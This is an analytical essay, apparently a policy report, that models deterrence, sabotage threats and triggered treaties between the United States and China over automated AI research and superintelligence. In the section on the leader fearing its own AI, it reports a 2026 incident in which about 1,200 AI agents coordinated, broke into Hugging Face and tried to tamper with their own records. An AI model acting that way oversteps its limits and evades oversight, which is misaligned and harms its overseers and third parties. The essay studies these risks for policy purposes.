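In Debs and Monteiro's model, a threat meant to stop the leader keeps the peace if the rival can see the leader's build-up and would act on what it saw. MAIM's critics doubt that the rival could see the build-up, and that it would act if it did.

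### Whether the rival could see the line

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a threat can deter only if the rival can monitor the forbidden activity and the leader cannot get what it wants without engaging in it. Fully automated research is a poor choice of activity to forbid because it comes so late that the rival might have only days or weeks to notice and respond. AI's contribution to research also grows smoothly, so a leader can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Even developers cannot predict how capable their next model will be, and they can add to its abilities after training. A foreign government would have to judge both the leader's progress and its models' abilities through spies.

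Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope to gain them through the threat of sabotage. MIRI's essay calls this circular, because the rival needs inspections before it can credibly threaten to punish what it cannot otherwise see. To avoid this, the rival would have to threaten something unrelated to the project, which the essay treats as unprecedented and hard to distinguish from blackmail.

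*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that most projections put months or years between the start of recursive self-improvement and superintelligence, which leaves time to act. States can get initial information by spying on lightly protected laboratories, and inspections can follow. The paper also argues that a threat can work without a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has tested the threshold by bringing down the American power grid.

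The power grid is a weak comparison. A grid failure would be obvious, so a vague threshold can still deter an attack on the grid. A vague threshold for automated research leaves the rival unsure both where the line is and whether the leader has crossed it. The time the projections allow is also useful only if the rival notices the recursion near its start.

MIRI's own remedy is to move the line back to steps that outsiders can monitor, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. This fits Debs and Monteiro's result better because it ties the threat to the visible part of the build-up. But this would also mean losing the medical and economic benefits of those chips, which makes it much harder to persuade the leader to accept the limit.

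### Whether the threat would stop the leader

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence works because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim knows who launched it, and retaliation is almost certain. They find these conditions weak or missing in MAIM. A government that threatened to sabotage a laboratory could also face threats in return. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Chinese leaders might prefer some risk of American dominance to a nuclear response.

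Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this judges the policy by the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence punishes an attack afterwards, while sabotage stops a project before it finishes, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. Sabotage can discourage the leader even if nobody ever learns who carried it out. They also expect opinion to change as governments grasp the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

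The point about attribution is sound but incomplete, because under the policy states would also announce in advance what they would sabotage and how. A government that has published its planned responses cannot easily deny involvement when one of them happens, so it may have to choose between making a clear threat and keeping an attack deniable.

It is also uncertain how much sabotage would achieve. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. In strategy games that Abecassis describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He has not seen sabotage stop development in any of these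 games, though he admits that the sample is small.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a leader might as well ignore the threat, since the worst that could happen is losing its project, which it would also lose by giving in. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can still be useful because it pushes the leader towards methods that alarm others less and forces it to divert money from research to protection. A leader that carries on regardless also shows its intentions, which gives others clearer grounds for stronger measures.

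The example suggests when Rehman and colleagues are right. A failed attempt is worse for the leader than no attempt only because of the cost of the build-up. If the build-up costs 3, the leader goes ahead when it has more than a 39% chance of success. If it costs 0.5, a 7% chance is enough, and sabotage would have to succeed more than nine times in ten to discourage the leader. The cost for AI research is probably near the low end, since companies would buy most of the chips for commercial reasons anyway. Sabotage that only delays the leader would then deter very little, although the threat of a wider war still might.

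### Whether the threat would make war more likely

Rehman and colleagues also fear that MAIM would put both countries on a hair trigger. Each would watch the other's laboratories with near paranoia, without knowing which advance was dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could lead to early or mistaken attacks. They add that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose outright preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' best work. But they attribute these dangers to the race for superintelligence itself and argue that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce them.

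A rival can be tempted to strike even without a doctrine that calls for it, but a doctrine adds to the pressure, because a government that has promised to act against automated research will find it harder to wait when the evidence is ambiguous. In the earlier table, the attacks made without evidence are the ones that hit a leader building nothing. Inspections could make up for this, but only if they begin before the first alarm.

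Michael Mazarr of RAND, who also worked on the joint critique, goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He thinks MAIM inverts the Cold War logic of forces that could survive a first strike, because it would make attacking first the normal response. He also expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give one country complete dominance. He instead proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which each side promises not to attack the other's AI industry, improves its intelligence gathering, keeps up in AI, and makes its own society and data centres hard to disrupt.

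Mazarr concedes that promises between the United States and China would be too weak on their own, and that his case would change if a single decisive threshold came into view. Gradual progress does not remove the problem, since Krainin's work on slow shifts showed that small steps can add up to a loss that a patient rival would rather fight than accept. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a race behind heavy defences, where outsiders could see little, would invite panic. In the model, a leader safe from sabotage can build whatever it likes. Mazarr wants continued investment in AI so that neither side falls far behind, but his approach, like Frelinger and Mueller's, offers less to a country already losing ground.

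### Whether speed or ambiguity is the greater danger

If attacks come from uncertainty, openness seems to be the remedy. In the Perry World House collection, Kreps argues for a faster and more open race. She starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions frighten another that cannot tell defence from preparation for attack, and she attributes the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 to this kind of uncertainty. In her account, AI is even harder to assess than nuclear weapons because there are no missiles to count. She expects artificial general intelligence to be 15 to 30 years away and wants to shorten the period of uncertainty before it arrives. Governments could follow one another's progress through published test results, the scale of training and energy use, without opening their laboratories to inspectors. Once artificial general intelligence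 exists, it might help leaders foresee how an opponent would interpret their actions.

Brundage sees the speed of AI development as a danger. He observes that companies once held back finished models for many months, while outside testers now often get days or weeks to examine them. He also notes that three leading companies say they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. Stability in the Cold War came only after years of work on doctrine, diplomacy and contacts between armed forces. But AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, leaving a government that feared for its nuclear deterrent little time to find out whether its fears were justified before striking.

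Part of this disagreement is about when artificial general intelligence will arrive. If it is decades away, the period of suspicion could be long, and shortening it may be worth some risk. If Brundage is right that AI will do almost all economically valuable computer work by the end of 2027, that period will be short anyway, and hurrying would gain little.

Speed also lowers the rival's chance of detecting a hidden build-up in time, while openness raises it. Suppose the rival has a one-in-four chance of discovering the build-up every three months. If the build-up takes a year, the rival has a 68% chance of discovering it in time, which is above the 61% that deters the leader in the example. If it takes six months, the chance falls to 44% and the leader is tempted to try. To restore deterrence at that speed, greater openness would have to raise the rival's quarterly chance from 25% to about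 37%. The signals that Kreps relies on mostly describe hardware and published models, so they may not raise the chance by that much.

A faster race may also reduce openness. Kreps acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress can lose out to one that does not, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. The competitive pressure Brundage describes would make secrecy more tempting for every participant.

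Even complete openness prevents war only if the leader can hold back. Debs and Monteiro model the leader as a government that decides whether to build, but companies do much of the research on AI, and Kreps notes that their schedules can differ from their governments'. If a government could not or would not stop its companies, the rival in an open race would see a large shift in power coming that no threat could prevent. It would again have to choose between fighting now and accepting worse terms later.

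## What would hold the leader to an agreement once its trigger fires

A rival that cannot rely on threats could instead seek a triggered agreement. Such an agreement is weakest when the trigger fires and the leader must decide whether to comply.

### Agreements that researchers have proposed

The philosopher William MacAskill has come closest to this idea. In an article that Forethought dates to January 2026, he suggests a global convention to govern an intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, sketches a deal between the United States and China. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) tie duties to computing power, the first through a "conditional" treaty and the second through a "Compute Pause Button". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has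 published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

| Proposal | What starts the duties | Duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's convention | Experts rule that an intelligence explosion has begun, guided by benchmarks, investment and economic data | The United States stops frontier AI development for a month and hosts treaty talks, which other states can join if they verifiably pause too | No set penalty, but the trigger comes early enough for others to withhold equipment or threaten force |
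| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | One state wins the race to superintelligence | The winner respects the other's sovereignty and shares the benefits | Unspecified, though advanced AI might one day enforce treaties |
| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Model development above a set amount of computing power | Audits of models, security and company governance | AI safety institutes with the power to order a pause |
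| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | A critical amount of computing power, or another threshold | No training beyond the threshold | Technical controls and global regulation |
| MIRI's draft | No milestone: the limits build up in stages | Limits on training and on dangerous research | Monitoring of AI chips, export controls and sanctions |

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that both countries might sign early because each would value a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources more than a 20% chance of having everything. The two are worth the same in Powell's model, so this argument depends on governments disliking risk. MacAskill and Moorhouse also recognize that the winner would have no incentive to share once the race was over.

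Computing power is easier to measure than AI ability, but it is an imperfect sign of what the rival fears, because a laboratory could hand most of its research to AI systems without starting an unusually large training run. Chan and colleagues suggest indicators more closely tied to automation, such as the share of research contributions made by AI and how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. Because much of this data exists only inside the companies, they want governments to consider requiring companies to report it to officials and outside auditors.

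MIRI's draft agreement would take effect without waiting for a milestone. In announcing it, MIRI warned that AI development probably has a point of no return, after which people could not recover from having built AI with the wrong goals, and that automated research makes this point hard to foresee. If so, an agreement triggered by a measurement may start too late.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also starts with limits. In its scenario, NATO's members and China sign first and agree on the conditions for relaxing them. Starting early means the leader doesn't have to make a sudden sacrifice when the trigger fires. But the temptation returns when the limits might be relaxed, because the state that would gain most from renewed development has the most reason to claim that the conditions are met.

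### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

Governments are far from any of these agreements. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the November summit that the two sides would use the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, share practices for testing advanced models and keep human judgment in control (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

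President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's statement afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. He added that this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the commitment. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes an account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

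Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and moderate safety rules, but he also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). At the summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (quoted by VOA).

None of these announcements limits automated AI research, specifies a milestone or sets a penalty. A shared way of testing models would still be useful if the two governments ever tried to define a trigger.

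### What obeying costs the leader

Once the trigger fires, the leader can obey the agreement or continue development. Suppose the agreement caps its chance of winning a war at 0.5, while continuing would raise that chance to 0.9. If the stake is worth 20 over all years and war would leave 16 of it, the extra 0.4 is worth 0.4 × 16 = 6.4 to the leader. The leader obeys only if it would lose at least 6.4 by continuing, about a third of the whole stake, through harm that others can still inflict or benefits they can still withhold.

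In general, with p_c for the leader's chance under the cap and p_b for its chance after a breach, the punishment F has to satisfy

F ≥ (p_b − p_c)(1 − d)/(1 − δ).

The result is the same no matter how the two sides divide the bargaining surplus, as long as they divide it the same way before and after. With an even split, obeying is worth 10 to the leader and continuing is worth 16.4.

A looser cap needs less enforcement. If the agreement let the leader's chance rise to 0.68, the punishment would need to be worth only about 3.5. But 0.68 is the highest chance a rival in the example will tolerate, and only if the rival collects the whole surplus in later years.

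The punishment must be larger when a breach might go undetected. If others had an even chance of discovering a breach, the punishment would have to be worth 12.8, or nearly four-fifths of what the leader would then have.

Duties are easier to enforce when they require the leader to give up little. The one-month pause in MacAskill's convention would lower the leader's payoff by about 0.03 if it merely postponed the leader's gain. He assumes that the American lead is longer than a month, so the pause would not let anyone else overtake the United States. But the pause would also do little for the rival, because the leader would still have to decide afterward whether to accept real limits, and the 6.4 gain would still be available. MacAskill considers the objection that the talks would produce unenforceable treaties, since the United States would soon hold all the power. He answers that it might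 comply anyway, or that the talks could move further AI development into an international project. The second answer is stronger, because a joint project would reduce the separate American gain that makes a breach tempting.

### Why the punishment shrinks as the leader grows

War is the heaviest punishment the rival can impose, and in the example its deterrent effect fades within months. Suppose the leader's chance of winning a war rises at a constant rate from 0.5 to 0.9 over the year after a breach, and the rival attacks at some point during that year.

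| Months from breach to attack | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's value from war | Leader's gain or loss compared with obeying | Rival's value from war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 8.0 | −2.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 9.6 | −0.4 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 11.2 | +1.2 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 12.8 | +2.8 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 0.9 | 14.4 | +4.4 | 1.6 |

(The table leaves out the small benefits that both sides collect before the war starts.)

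Breaching the agreement leaves the leader worse off only if the rival attacks within a little under four months. If the attack comes later, the leader does better by breaching and fighting than by complying. The rival would still prefer war to acceptance until about the eighth month, since letting the leader finish would leave the rival with 3.6. From about the fourth month to the eighth, the rival would therefore be willing to carry out its threat, but the threat would no longer deter the leader. To enforce the agreement, the rival would have to detect the breach, confirm the evidence and go to war in a little under four months. If the climb took three years, it would have about eleven months.

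An embargo has the opposite weakness, because it works only if it lasts. A permanent embargo that took 0.32 of the stake from the leader every year would be worth exactly 6.4. If the leader learned within five years to make what others withheld, the same embargo would be worth 1.4. To hold the leader with a ten-year embargo, others would have to take about 0.8 of the stake each year, nearly all of the leader's income after the breach. A state with automated research is likely to find substitutes faster than embargoed states have in the past.

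A state also cannot threaten to withhold something it already withholds. The Straits Times reported that on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in other countries. If China were ever tempted to break an agreement, Washington would have less left to withhold. China has little chip trade to withhold in return because, according to Bessent, it orders few of the Nvidia H200 chips it may buy under licence.

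The remaining penalty for breaking the agreement is damage to the leader's reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the breach seemed to benefit the country. Governments normally hold one another to their word because they will have to deal with each other again, but a state with a decisive advantage might care much less about those dealings. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* links the value of reputation to continued gains from trade between states with and without advanced AI, which it treats as uncertain. Patell and Guest still expect some penalty, because the leader would have to rule as a feared hegemon instead of growing rich among willing partners. They think this is probably too little to make a promise believable on its own.

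### Promises by a stronger state and a later government

Patell and Guest distinguish two reasons why a rival might doubt a promise of restraint. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty may look heavy today but small to the much stronger state that later decides whether to risk it. If AI made the leader's economy ten times as large, a fine equal to a third of its present economy would be about 3% of the new one.

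The second, the type shift problem, is that a later government may want different things. Models of bargaining usually leave this possibility out. If each change of government carried a one-in-five chance of bringing in leaders who would break the agreement, the agreement would have about an even chance of surviving three changes. Patell and Guest think rivals may assume the worst by default, since nobody in government has ever held the power that a decisive advantage would bring.

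Sacrifices the leader makes today to show peaceful intent do little to settle either doubt. A government that intends to dominate its rivals gains even more from avoiding a preventive attack than a restrained government does, so it would give up at least as much to look peaceful. Patell and Guest see more promise in the leader exposing itself to a penalty, for example by housing many of its AI chips in a country that could seize or destroy them after a breach. Others could also pay the leader to comply, but an annual payment of 0.32 of the stake would leave the rival no better off than if the leader had continued.

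The leader may need to offer less reassurance than this implies. Patell and Guest reply that a real rival would be unsure whether AI can bring a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would use it to threaten other states' survival. The leader only has to lower the rival's estimate of the danger below the point where it would attack. If the rival also expects to catch up within some years, the leader's restraint has to last only until then.

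In the running example, the rival does better to wait if it thinks there is less than about a 57% chance that the jump comes and the leader exploits it, assuming today's terms would otherwise continue. A rival that gave each of the three conditions an 80% chance would put the combined chance at 51%, so it would hold back even without an agreement.

The reply is weaker once a trigger fires, because reaching the milestone is evidence that the leader is on track. If the rival became certain of that and of what AI can do, the same 80% suspicion about the leader's intentions would be enough to make it attack. Preventing an attack would then depend almost entirely on reassuring the rival about those intentions, at the point where the type shift problem is worst.

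A temporary lead also has a drawback, because a leader that expects to lose its advantage may fight to keep it. Burdette and Demelash warn of this in the case of a monopoly on AGI.

### When the leader fears its own AI

In the argument so far, the leader gains by continuing, and only other states could make it stop. The strongest objection is that the leader might lose control of what it builds. Katzke and Futerman, who warned that racing could start a war, add that if superintelligence could overwhelm a great power's armed forces, losing control of it would threaten the state that built it as much as any rival. They also argue that AI would bring a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is when theorists expect the risk of losing control to be highest.

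Katzke and Futerman add a political reason for restraint. Even an AI system that stayed under control would give whoever ran it enormous power at home, probably too much for democratic checks to survive. Legislators and courts in the leading state might therefore want the government to keep the agreement, whatever the effect on its rivals. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to race.

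Evidence for this fear already exists. Chan and colleagues report that recent AI systems have become harder to oversee. They describe a 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, set to work separately on security tests, coordinated over a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own records. They also warn that flawed systems could "poison" the development of their successors, which would matter most once AI systems were doing the research.

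How much the fear of losing control changes the leader's choice depends on the risk of that happening and on how bad the leader thinks it would be. In the next table, C measures how much worse than losing everything the leader considers a loss of control. At C = 0 the two are equally bad, and at C = 1 a loss of control is as much worse than losing everything as winning the whole stake is better. The entries show how large a punishment others would still need to threaten to hold the leader to the agreement.

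| Chance of losing control by going on | C = 0 | C = 1 | C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 5% | 5.6 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| 15% | 3.9 | 0.9 | None |
| 30% | 1.5 | None | None |

A leader that saw a 15% risk of catastrophe, and considered catastrophe far worse than defeat, would keep the agreement with little or no outside pressure. At 5%, it would still need a substantial threat. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) chose the 15% figure in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* after reviewing surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the risk of human extinction in those surveys are often about 5%, but between 38% and 51% of respondents see at least a 10% chance of outcomes that bad. These are opinions about a technology nobody has built, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge significant uncertainty in them.

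They use the figure in a model of two states that each either pause or race towards superintelligence. Winning safely is worth 1, and letting the other state win safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a winner that has raced has a 15% chance of losing control, in which case both states lose C. The table below applies their formulas to a contest in which the winner takes everything (W = 1) and a lead in capability strongly affects who wins. The frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

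| State | Pauses if the other pauses | Pauses even if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Frontrunner | At any C | C above 1.4 |
| Laggard | C above 3.6 | C above 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues name four "worlds" that follow from such thresholds. In Preemption, two equal states race because C is below 1.6. In Trust, where C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it expects the other to. In Safe Harmony, where C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races to overtake it, as happens here when C is between 1.4 and 3.6.

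The laggard is harder to restrain than the frontrunner on these numbers, which seems to reverse the worry about a leader breaking its word. This is because a frontrunner that pauses in the model keeps its lead, and still has an 88% chance of reaching superintelligence first if the laggard pauses too. The triggered agreement in the running example would instead make the frontrunner give up most of its expected rise in power. The model therefore shows that fear can make a leader slow down for safety's sake, but not that fear would make it accept a cap on its power. The two states' chances of winning also always add up to one, so one of them builds superintelligence even when both pause, and the model doesn't cover a lasting ban.

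The thresholds are sensitive to the risk from racing. If that risk were 5% instead of 15%, two equal states would need a C of about 2.9 instead of 1.6 before either would match the other's pause. Roussel and colleagues also treat the contest as a single decision and assume that both states put the same value on C. Their paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025.

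They argue that governments increasingly see losing control as a serious danger. They cite polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence (SI) until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, as well as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the founding of national AI safety institutes. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so American policy has been less consistent than these examples suggest. His remark in November that whoever wins SI wins comes close to saying that W equals 1, the case in which restraint is hardest. Yet he and Xi both spoke of keeping people in control, and that shared concern is the most promising basis for an agreement.

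Fear of losing control holds the leader back only if obeying removes the danger. If the rival would go on and run the same 15% risk, the leader would face that risk either way, and others would have to threaten a punishment of about 5.4 even if the leader thought a loss of control far worse than defeat. Katzke and Futerman therefore put their hope in verification. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy, the conditions under which states have verified arms agreements. That may be true of a secret state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but much less so of automated research hidden among a company's ordinary work.

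The leader's fear of losing control of its AI may also fade. If its engineers became confident that they could control their systems, the leader would again stand to gain the full 6.4 by going on. Both states have good reason to support research on making AI controllable, but each success would weaken this restraint, and other states would need another penalty to replace it.

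## When a trigger prevents an attack and when it invites one

The rival has to choose between waiting and attacking before it knows what the leader will do. In the running example, its choice depends on the leader's chance of winning next year, averaged over everything the rival thinks might happen. The rival attacks if that average is above about 0.68 and otherwise does better to wait.

This is the limit found earlier. More exactly, it is 0.684, the chance p′ at which the rival's best peaceful deal, 20 − 15.2p′, equals the 9.6 it gets from fighting now. The figures below are illustrations built on Powell's model with assumed values, not estimates of how any real government would behave.

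### Early, late and staged triggers

If the rival fully trusts the leader to keep the agreement, the outcome depends on what the leader's duties are and when they begin.

| What follows when the trigger fires | Rival's best peaceful deal | Rival's value from fighting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits, and the jump comes next year | 6.32 | 9.60 | War at once |
| A five-year pause, then the same jump | 6.32 when the pause ends | 9.60 | War when the pause ends |
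| A rise spread evenly over five years | 8.86 | 9.60 | War |
| A rise spread evenly over seven years | 9.94 | 9.60 | Peace possible |
| A cap that holds the leader's chance at 0.5 | 12.40 | 9.60 | Peace possible |
| The trigger fires only after the jump | 5.60 | 1.60 | The rival gives way |

On its own, the five-year pause only postpones the war, as does any long wait before a sudden jump. The delay is worth about 0.9 units at today's value, because the 4 units that war destroys are lost five years later. The pause prevents the war only if something else changes in the meantime, for example if the two states agree on a cap.

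A pause can also become harder to police the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that both stop improving their AI while their stocks of computing power keep growing. At the start, a follower that is six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the frozen frontier. Two years later it would need less than six, because it would have far more computing power. As the time to respond to a breakout shrinks, each country has to pay for closer monitoring. In the main example, monitoring becomes too expensive to be worth it after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

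Gan applies this test to Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for a joint American and Chinese pause from 2035 to 2040. Five years is well beyond any of these limits. The limits depend on assumed national payoffs and on computing power that doubles every six months, so they are not forecasts. The general point holds with other numbers as long as chips keep accumulating, which suggests that a pause on training should come with a cap on chips.

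As the earlier calculation showed, spreading the rise over time prevents war only if the rise takes at least seven years. Splitting it into stages does not shorten that minimum. Suppose the agreement lets the leader's chance rise to 0.68 next year and then holds it there. A peaceful deal (worth 9.66 to the rival) exists if the final step to 0.9 comes in the seventh year, but not if it comes in the sixth. In Krainin's model of slow shifts, a shift in power can likewise cause a war after some delay. A staged agreement that looks stable at first may therefore lead to war in its fourth or fifth year.

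A trigger that fires after the jump prevents an attack only because the rival can no longer gain by attacking. Fighting would bring it 1.6 and giving way brings it 5.6. Giving way becomes the better choice even before the jump is complete. If the rest of the rise would take another year, this happens once the leader's chance of winning is above about 0.60. A government that expects the trigger to fire that late will decide today whether to attack, as if there were no agreement.

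These results all favour an early trigger, but an early trigger is hard to define. Participants interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided over red lines, thresholds that set off a strong response from developers or governments. One said that lines drawn too early could handicap useful work and that lines drawn too late are "useless when you actually need them". Some treaty supporters respond by giving up on finding the right moment. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by FAR.AI, argues for stopping soon because "we also don't know where the line is". Stopping soon avoids the timing problem, but it requires a large sacrifice from the leader before any jump is in sight, which a triggered agreement was supposed to avoid.

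### How much trust the rival needs

A real rival would doubt that the leader will obey when the trigger fires. Let q be the probability the rival assigns to obedience. A cap holds the leader's chance of winning at 0.5 if it obeys, but that chance rises to 0.9 if it does not. The leader's expected chance of winning, as the rival sees it, stays at or below 0.684 only when q is at least about 0.54.

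The threshold depends heavily on what the leader could gain by breaking its word. The table gives the lowest q at which the rival still waits.

| Cap on the leader's chance | Rises to 0.7 without restraint | Rises to 0.8 | Rises to 0.9 | Rises to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5% | 29% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 39% | 54% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 16% | 58% | 72% | 79% |

If the unrestrained rise stopped at 0.7, a rival would wait even if it thought the leader almost certain to cheat, because an 8% chance that the leader complies is enough. This supports writing the agreement while the expected jump is modest. It also means that estimates of the jump, on which experts disagree widely, matter as much to the rival as the leader's honesty.

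A stricter cap requires less trust, but it gives the leader more reason to cheat. By the previous section's formula, others would have to threaten a punishment worth 8.0 to hold the leader to a cap of 0.4, compared with 6.4 for a cap of 0.5 and 4.8 for a cap of 0.6. The rival's estimate of q should therefore fall as the cap tightens, so the strictest cap is not necessarily the safest.

How much war would destroy matters even more. If war destroyed 10% of the stake instead of 20%, the rival would need to put q at about 90%. If it destroyed 30%, 7% would be enough. Two governments that feared a ruinous war could therefore accept an agreement that neither trusted much, while a rival that thought it could limit a strike and its damage would need to trust the leader almost completely.

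The 54% is also the most favourable case, because it assumes that in later years the rival keeps everything the leader cannot take by force. If the two sides split the bargaining surplus evenly after the trigger, the rival needs about 85%. If the leader kept the whole surplus, a cap of 0.5 would not be enough even with perfect trust, and the agreement would have to hold the leader's chance to about 0.43. A cap on power therefore needs a clause on how the two sides divide the benefits, and the stronger state might break that clause too.

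The rival could also worry less if a broken promise did less harm. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten another state's survival. They list, for example, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a company's AI should behave. IAPS describes a stricter form, in which American AI systems would refuse to help overthrow a foreign government and would block attempts to build a successor without that rule. If such a rule worked, the leader's usable power after a breach would stay below 0.9, and the table shows how quickly the required trust falls as that figure drops. IAPS expects Washington to be reluctant to accept such a strict limit. Beijing would also have to be convinced that the American armed forces used no other model.

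### What the rival learns when the trigger fires

So far we have assumed that the rival knows the jump is coming, but today neither side knows whether it will. Let r be the chance that it does, and suppose that without a trigger the rival would find out only once the leader was already stronger. The rival therefore has to decide in advance whether to attack, and it attacks if r is above about 57%, the same threshold as in the previous section.

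An accurate trigger changes this, because the rival can wait to see whether it fires. If it never fires, the rival has no jump to fear and so no reason to fight. If it fires, the odds have not yet moved, so the rival can still attack on today's terms, and it does so only if q is too low.

| | Rival trusts the leader enough (q at least 54%) | Rival does not (q below 54%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarmed rival** (r above 57%) | Without a trigger, war. With one, peace. | Without a trigger, war. With one, war only if it fires. |
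| **Calm rival** (r below 57%) | Peace either way. | Without a trigger, peace. With one, war if it fires. |

A trigger makes war less likely with a rival that was already alarmed, but can make it more likely with one that was not. Without a trigger, a distrustful rival that puts the chance of a jump at 70% would attack today. With a trigger, it waits, and the chance of war falls from 100% to 70%. A distrustful rival that puts the chance of a jump at 40% would never attack without a trigger, because it would discover the jump too late to stop it. With a trigger, the chance of war rises from zero to 40%.

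In that last case, the trigger lowers the two states' combined expected value but raises the rival's. By the same arithmetic, the rival's rises from 10.9 to 12.0, because it no longer risks being surprised by a much stronger leader, while the leader's falls from 9.1 to 6.4. A rival that doesn't trust the leader may therefore press hard for a trigger even if it expects the duties to fail, since it can still use the trigger as an alarm. The leader would do well to ask whether the rival wants the duties or only the measurement.

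MIRI asks why governments have not already gone beyond export controls and begun threatening or sabotaging one another's AI projects. In the model, the simplest answer is that they do not expect a large jump soon enough. If so, today's rivals belong in the calm row, where a trigger helps only if they trust the leader. Trust between the United States and China is low, so measurement without a way to make the duties believable would put them in the cell where a trigger does the most harm.

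One reasonable objection is that rivals will learn about the jump anyway, through spies, published test results and the companies' own announcements. Suppose the rival's intelligence services had an even chance of spotting the jump in time. Then a distrustful rival that put r at 40% would already have a 20% chance of fighting, and the trigger would add 20 points instead of 40. The more a rival can see for itself, the less an agreed measurement adds to the danger, and the more the agreed duties are worth having. But outsiders can see little of how much research AI is doing, so they would learn a good deal from a trigger based on automation.

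### The rival's reasons to move early

In the table, a distrustful rival waits for the trigger because waiting does it no harm. In practice, waiting may weaken its position. The leader might harden its data centres as the milestone approaches, or grow stronger before anyone agrees that the trigger has fired. If the leader's chance had already risen to 0.5 by then, a distrustful rival that thought the jump more than about 71% likely would do better to attack beforehand.

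A known deadline also invites the argument that a state should act before it passes. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played the leaders of nuclear powers in simulated crises. The study records the motive "act now before balance shifts" in every game about a rising and a declining power. One model wrote, "I must seize this opportunity." The models' training data presumably included the theory they were acting out, and they had nothing to lose, so the games are poor evidence of how governments would behave. They do show how readily the argument arises when a scenario gives a state limited time to act.

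The obvious remedy is to set the trigger earlier, before the leader's odds begin to change. The rival then loses nothing by waiting, and a mistake does less harm. But an earlier milestone is less closely tied to what the rival fears. A threshold on computing power can miss automated research, and it could also fire during an ordinary product launch. A government that saw the trigger miss once would go back to relying on its own guesses.

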